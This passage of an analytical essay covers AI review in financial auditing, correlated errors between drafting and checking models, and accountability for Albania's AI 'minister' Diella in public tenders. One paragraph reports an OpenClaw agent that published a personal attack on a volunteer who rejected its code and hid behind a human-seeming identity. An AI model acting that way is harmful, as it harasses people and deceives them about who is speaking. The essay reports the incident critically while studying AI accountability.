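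As with an agency's refusal letter, a well-written memo is no longer evidence that anyone read the contracts, so the reviewer needs to see which ones the auditor opened and what she changed in the draft. The reviewer can also read a few contracts and form a view before reading the memo. The FRC suggests that reviewers of AI output form an independent view of at least part of it, and it would make sense to do so for the judgements that matter most to the audit opinion.

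### When the drafter and the checker miss the same errors

Firms can also have a second language model check the first. The FRC recommends this where appropriate, because different models have different abilities and biases. It adds that even the same model can usefully review its own work under a different prompt. A new prompt may catch a clause the model overlooked because it was attending to something else, but is less likely to correct a misunderstanding of what the clause means.

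A second model helps less the more its mistakes overlap with the first one's. Suppose a client's records contain 1,000 errors and the drafting model misses 50. If a checker misses 10 per cent of errors, and its mistakes are independent of the drafter's, it will miss five of those 50. But if it misses 60 per cent of those 50, 30 errors will get through, six times as many.

Testing the checker alone would not reveal this difference. Both checkers in the table miss 100 of the 1,000 errors, so both would score 90 per cent.

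| Errors the checker would miss | Independent checker | Similar checker |
|---|---|---|
| Among the 50 the drafter missed | 5 | 30 |
| Among the 950 the drafter found | 95 | 70 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

The checker helps the firm only with the errors in the first row, since the drafter has already found those in the second. A weaker checker can therefore be the better choice. A human who misses 20 per cent of all errors, independently of the model, would let through ten of the 50 that the drafter missed, while the similar model would let through 30. The human loses this advantage if she reads only the model's summary. Likewise, the second clerk in the Mississippi judge's chambers cannot notice what a draft leaves out by reading only the draft.

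The 60 per cent in this example is an assumption, and the true figure will vary with the models and the task. Models that learned from much the same text may share its gaps and so make some of the same mistakes. In the legal experiments with chatbots and arbitration-style questions, models' answers varied less than people's, although agreeing on a disputed question is not the same as making the same mistake. Models can also fail together because of a fault in their input. If the scanner drops page 14 of a contract, every model that reads the scan will miss the refund clause on that page, whichever company made the model.

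A firm can use its own past work to measure how often a drafting model and a checking model miss the same errors. It could run the drafting model on contracts from closed audits in which auditors had already found the errors by hand, and record the errors the model misses. It would then run several possible checking models on those contracts to see which finds the most of these errors. Certifying each model separately does not test how well the two work together. The firm would have to repeat the test whenever a supplier updates either model, because an update could make the two more likely to miss the same errors.

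The same arithmetic applies to everyone who looks at the accounts. The lift company's finance staff may use a language model to decide when to count revenue, the engagement team may use a similar one to test that decision, and the quality reviewer may use a third to look for weak points in the file. In *Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at Forum for Auditors of Small Businesses*, Logothetis said he also wants to modernise inspections with the help of AI. If all four models misread the same clause, all four parties will agree that nothing is wrong. This can happen even if none of them owns shares in the company or owes anyone a favour, so the usual questions about independence would not detect it. A regulator could ask firms to record which models the client and the auditor used for the same judgement, and inspectors could read a few of the underlying contracts without AI.

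### Why the signature stays with the firm

*Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) gives an economic explanation of why a company can't buy an audit opinion from a software supplier, even if AI can read the contracts, draft the memo and check it. The paper distinguishes where a user starts and directs a task from where someone keeps the evidence, reviews the work, signs it and defends it afterwards. AI agents that combine tools from many suppliers make it easy to move the first outside a firm, but the second is much harder to move.

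In Hydari and Muzaffar's theory, whether a task can go to an outside supplier depends on how much work it takes to check that the output is correct and defensible, and on whether responsibility for it can pass to somebody else, by contract or under the rules of a profession. If the task is extracting the start date from a lift contract, an auditor can check the date in seconds and a supplier can promise to pay for mistakes. Checking an opinion on the accounts properly means repeating much of the audit, and the firm cannot transfer its professional duty by contract. They therefore expect a firm to buy in the extraction and keep the sign-off.

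This is a theory illustrated with examples, not a finding from data on audit firms. It also depends partly on law, because a legislature could license a software company to sign audit opinions and make it pay for errors. The company would then need much of what an audit firm has, including files, reviewers, insurance and someone to answer the inspector's questions, and investors would still want to know who had looked at the evidence.

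Requiring a partner to sign the audit opinion doesn't ensure that people in the firm make the judgements behind it. Similarly, an arbitrator who has five days to finalise a draft award is responsible for it but may have little time to check it. An audit partner is in a somewhat better position, because a quality reviewer sees the file before the opinion is issued and an inspector from outside the firm may see it afterwards. Either can ask her why she accepted the revenue figure. But if a firm uses AI to halve the hours on an audit and gives the partner none of the time saved, she will be answerable for work she has had little chance to examine.

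The partner can also lose control of decisions in less visible ways. Hydari and Muzaffar use the term "rule debt" for the burden that builds up when staff write an organisation's rules into instructions for AI agents, where the rules have no owner, version history or tests. For example, an auditor might tell an agent to ignore refund clauses worth less than £5,000, which is sensible for a client with three such clauses. If the next year's team reuses the instruction after the client has started offering £4,000 refunds on 600 contracts, the agent ignores £2.4 million in potential refunds. The imaginary firms in the FRC's examples avoid some of this problem by making auditors use prompts that specialists have written and tested. For the board minutes tool, an auditor who wants to change a prompt can consult a central technical team.

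A partner's ability to question the output also depends on what she learned earlier in her career. She may doubt a model's reading of an installation contract because she read hundreds of them as a junior. In its guidance, the FRC mentions the danger of human expertise eroding, but sets it aside to concentrate on the quality of individual audits. The harm will take years to appear, once people who have mostly reviewed AI output become partners. Firms could have juniors read the random sample of contracts that the tool passed over, which would both train the juniors and test the tool.

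## Albania's AI minister and decisions without an accountable person

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister in his new cabinet. He said it would make all decisions on public tenders, the competitions in which companies bid for government contracts. According to Dawn, he promised that this would make tenders "100 per cent corruption-free". Nobody could question Diella about a decision the way an inspector can question the partner who signed an audit opinion. Rama did not explain what a company could do if Diella wrongly rejected its bid.

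### What the decrees made Rama responsible for

Diella began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the state's online services portal. Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim* quotes government figures of 972,000 interactions by September and 36,000 documents with Diella's digital seal. This clerical work is useful but requires far less judgement than choosing between bids.

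President Bajram Begaj signed individual decrees for 16 ministers but none for Diella, according to the Bulgarian news report *В Албания заведоха дело срещу виртуалния министър*. His decree of 12 September appointing Rama also made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". The cabinet decree three days later repeated this, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026). Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* describes how Rama relied on the wording when he gave Diella the floor in parliament.

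Rama therefore answers for the program's existence and operation, but the wording does not cover who answers for a rejected bid. Vanguardia's *Diella, la primera ‘ministra’ en Albania de IA contra la corrupción* reports that the government never named a person legally responsible for Diella's decisions. Diella has no staff or budget of its own. The state's information technology agency, AKSHI, built and runs it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI.

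Diella has not decided any publicly known tender. In September 2026 Reida Kashta, the head of Albania's procurement agency, told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was "still in development", according to Vanguardia. Officials had only just finished writing the technical specifications. We therefore cannot tell from this case whether an AI would choose winners more honestly than officials do.

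### What the Constitutional Court decided

Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to annul the passages about Diella. They argued that the president had invented a new kind of ministry and given the prime minister duties that neither the constitution nor any law provides for. The court rejected the request by a majority on 8 October 2026 (Albanian Daily News, *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment*, 2026) and published its reasons a month later.

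The court did not rule on whether an AI system can be a minister. It can review general rules, but these passages concerned only Rama. It can settle disputes between state bodies about their powers, but the members of parliament had not shown that anyone had infringed any of theirs. It can also check whether someone is eligible for an office, but it found that the decrees had not appointed Diella to one. 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) reports that the court described Diella as a platform without legal personality that helps process data on tenders.

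The ruling on disputes between state bodies makes a future challenge difficult. The opposition claimed that the president had interfered with the powers of the prime minister, the cabinet and parliament. Rama and his ministers were unlikely to complain about a decree that served their plan, and parliament had approved the cabinet.

Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They thought the court should have decided the main question, because a minister must be a human being who bears political and legal responsibility. Another judge agreed with the result but thought the court should have stopped after finding that the passages were not general rules. He warned that ruling on grounds the opposition had not raised could make it harder for others to bring those arguments later.

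Under the principles the majority set out, using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power, and the body or official who holds the power by law remains responsible for whatever they do with AI. Institutions also need a clear legal basis for using AI, human oversight, and a way to suspend a system if someone may have tampered with its data.

By these principles, a rejected company should turn to whichever public body has the legal power to decide its tender. This is sensible, but it needs detailed rules to support it. KShH and SCiDEV (2025), two Albanian civil society organisations, say the existing Albanian rules offer technical guidance without clear legal duties or arrangements for supervision and responsibility.

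Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice Diella uses, had to decide whom to sue over the use of her image. She sued the cabinet, AKSHI, a state-owned company and Rama, according to Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026). In February 2026 she told reporters that her contract covered only the e-Albania assistant and that nobody had asked her about a minister. The government calls her claim unfounded.

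### The investigation at AKSHI

Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors are investigating whether managers at AKSHI rigged tenders. Proto Thema's *Χιονοστιβάδα αποκαλύψεων στην Αλβανία* reports that 19 tenders, worth about 59 million euros in total, are under investigation. The prosecutors accuse the agency's former director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, of treating bidders unequally and belonging to a structured criminal group, according to Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case*. Both women deny the charges.

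The investigation was still going on in October 2026, and Karçanaj had to report to the prosecutors twice a month (Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtuesja e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj del pas 3 orësh nga SPAK!*). It had already spread beyond the agency. In September a court suspended the head of the intelligence service and placed her under house arrest (Tirana Times' *House Arrest Ordered for Albania’s Intelligence Chief*, 2026).

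These are allegations, and none concerns Diella directly. 24 Ore's *OCCRP*, a summary of an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, states that Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders and that no court had convicted any of the people involved. There is also no sign that anyone used the platform itself for wrongdoing.

The allegations suggest that an AI evaluator might not solve the problem. Prosecutors suspect that officials favoured certain companies by setting unlawful criteria. If a tender demands experience that only one company has, even a program that applies the criteria correctly will choose that company.

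Prosecutors also say that members of the group intimidated competitors into withdrawing their appeals. Gerond Meçe, a technology entrepreneur, said that men seized him in August 2025, hooded him and threatened to kill him unless his company dropped its complaints about more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. If this is true, the group used threats to block appeals by losing bidders, and a better way of scoring bids would not have protected them. A program that alerted an outside inspector whenever a company suddenly withdrew several complaints might be more useful.

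### The responsibility gap, many hands and the moral crumple zone

Suppose Diella starts evaluating tenders, and a building firm offers to repair a school roof for 240,000 euros. The program reads an expired insurance certificate, misses the renewal on the next page and excludes the bid. A rival gets the contract for 270,000 euros.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap in 2004. We normally hold people responsible for a machine if they can predict and control what it does. A machine that learns can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have foreseen, so it seems unfair to blame either of them, and the machine itself cannot be held responsible.

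The missed page is a poor example of such a gap, because anyone who builds a program to read documents should test whether it reads every page. A better example would be a program that learned from old contracts to treat an odd combination of harmless details as a sign of fraud. Even then, somebody chose to let an unpredictable program exclude bidders, and that person can be asked to justify the choice. They may deserve less blame than an official who deliberately threw out a good bid. Matthias's argument is therefore stronger as a point about blame than as a reason why nobody should have to answer for the decision.

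In 1996, Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, described a different difficulty, the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a computer system, it can be hard to find anyone who is responsible for the harm it does. In the roof case, AKSHI might have failed to test the program on two-page certificates, the procurement agency might have made exclusions automatic, and the school authority might have accepted the result without checking it. Each could have prevented the error, and each can truthfully say that the others could have too. All three would be at fault, but it would be difficult to decide how much of the fault belongs to each.

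Madeleine Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where someone with little control gets the blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person closest to an automated system may absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the reputation of the system and its owners. For example, a junior employee might have three hours to confirm 90 of Diella's exclusions, or two minutes for each. If she confirms the roof firm's exclusion, her name goes on the letter and she gets the reprimand. The agency can claim that it has held someone to account, but her replacement will still have only two minutes to check each exclusion.

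### An interview study of AI unaccountability

In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) sought to identify the conditions under which nobody can properly answer for an AI system, even with the best efforts. They analysed 15 papers, then re-examined 27 interviews they had conducted with AI professionals for a broader project. Thirteen of the interviewees took a technical perspective on accountability, seven a legal one and seven a social one. The researchers identified 20 conditions in nine groups and turned each into a question that a regulator or auditor could ask about a system.

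The list includes the problem of many hands, both within an organisation and between companies, and "nominal responsibility", in which a person is formally responsible but lacks the authority to intervene, much like the employee with 90 exclusions. Other conditions are programs too opaque to understand, software that changes after its developers have moved on, and companies that put profit or speed first. Two conditions appeared in the interviews but not in the papers. Some interviewees asserted that nobody can punish an AI system, without giving a legal or philosophical reason. The interviews also suggested that people who build or run AI systems often do not know the ethical guidelines and professional standards for their work. A new Albanian standard for AI in tenders would have little effect until procurement staff knew about it.

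The researchers tried their questions on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents, and detected 17 of the 20 conditions. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software library. The agent used an identity that seemed human, and nobody could identify its operator for more than a week. The volunteer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent.

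The most important difference between Diella and OpenClaw is that Diella's operators are publicly known. But Diella also has an invented personality. In a video shown to parliament, the avatar said it had no personal ambitions or interests. That may be true of a program, but the people who write its rules and run its servers can have both.

The 17 out of 20 figure is less striking than it looks, partly because some questions, such as whether the system can learn from consequences as a person would, will get much the same answer for almost any AI. Nguyen and colleagues also acknowledge that OpenClaw is unusually autonomous and that they tested only one case. They found their papers mainly through a single database, and the interviewers had not set out to ask about all these conditions. The study's passage counts show how much material supports each condition, not how common the condition is.

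The study is more useful for sorting the conditions by what would resolve them. An organisation can deal with some of them now, for instance by allocating responsibility clearly among its staff. Most would need new rules or different incentives. A few concern capacities that an AI system lacks, such as the ability to experience punishment. The researchers argue that in those cases governments can only make a person or organisation liable regardless of fault, or restrict where the system may operate. Their claim that accountability can be impossible "regardless of effort" therefore applies only while the existing arrangement stays in place, and a government that has given a program too many decisions can take some of them back.

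### Five remedies for a rejected bidder

The roof firm needs the three elements of Bovens's definition of accountability: an explanation, somebody it can question before a body that will judge the answer, and consequences if the exclusion was wrong. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) lists correcting the error, punishing those responsible, compensating the victim and preventing a repetition as possible consequences. The firm most wants its bid back in the competition before the school signs a contract with the rival.

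| Remedy | Explanation | Questions and judgement | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named official | Yes, if she has the file | Yes | Correction, if she has the authority |
| Liability of the institution | Not necessarily | A court can judge the claim | Compensation |
| Duties on the supplier | Records that make one possible | Mostly from the government | Repair of the program |
| Software that gives accounts | Yes, if it is accurate | In part | None that the software can suffer |
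| A ban on delegation | Only if the official has looked | Yes | Annulment, if the firm can prove a breach |

A named official is the quickest remedy when a program rejects a bid because it missed the renewal of a certificate. The firm can call her, and she can check the certificate and readmit the bid the same day. To do this, she needs the complete file, enough time and the power to overrule the program without asking anyone. If she lacks any of these, naming her creates a "moral crumple zone", in which she takes the blame for errors she had little power to prevent. The record should therefore also name the manager who set her workload, so that a reviewer can ask him why he thought two minutes was enough to check a bid.

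If the institution is liable regardless of individual fault, the firm does not have to find out who was at fault. To recover the 25,000 euros it would have earned on the roof, it has to prove only that the exclusion was wrong and that it would otherwise have won. Institutional liability deals well with the responsibility gap and the problem of many hands, and it fits the Constitutional Court's principle that responsibility stays with the public body. But the authority could pay quietly without fixing the program, which could then fail to read the second page of the next certificate. The authority would have more reason to fix the fault if the money came out of its own budget and it had to publish the cause of each payment.

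Duties on the supplier would help prevent a repeat. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) argues that whoever accepts an output and acts on it is responsible, because they could have refused it. It also points out that suppliers' terms usually pass the risk to the user. The argument is fairly strong against a government that chose the software, if its staff could have recognised the error. The building firm did not choose the software and has no contract with the supplier.

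The government can use its contract to require a log of every page the program read, a deadline for repairing faults and a contribution to any compensation. Officials had only just finished Diella's specifications in September 2026, so there may still be time to add such terms. Burgess also thinks that responsibility could extend to AI agents themselves when it becomes impractical to trace. This would not help the roof firm collect compensation, because the Constitutional Court found that Diella has neither independent assets nor legal responsibility of its own, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

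Cranefield and Oren want to design software that can take part in the accountability process. The program would work out when it has to give someone an explanation, keep the information it needs, answer questions and change how it works afterwards. It could tell the roof firm within seconds that it had excluded the bid because the insurance expired on 31 March. The firm could point to the next page, and the program could check it and refer the bid to an official. This might resolve many disputes well before anyone signed a contract.

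However, the program that missed the page would also write the explanation, and might repeat its mistake there. The explanation should at least cite the page the program relied on, so that a person can check it. Cranefield and Oren expect a rational software agent to put more effort into tasks for which it could face sanctions. But a programmer has to build in that incentive and can remove it, and nobody is worse off when the program receives a penalty. Their proposal is a research agenda and does not yet show that such software works in a real tender.

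Lastly, parliament could forbid officials to delegate the decision to exclude a bidder, but the employee with two minutes per file would probably comply by clicking "confirm". As with arbitrators who use AI, it would be hard to prove that she had left the decision to the program. A more practical rule would let the program flag a bid but require the official to write down which document fails, on which page and why. To exclude the roof firm, she would have to open the insurance certificate. The rule would add a few minutes to each exclusion and no time to the bids she admits. If the program wrongly let through an unqualified company, competitors would have a good reason to object.

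Most of these remedies start only when the firm complains, so they don't help a businessman who fears for his life if he does. An inspector from outside the agency could regularly check a random sample of excluded bids against the original documents. The inspector would also have to read the tender criteria, since a bid can fail rigged criteria even when the program has read every page correctly.
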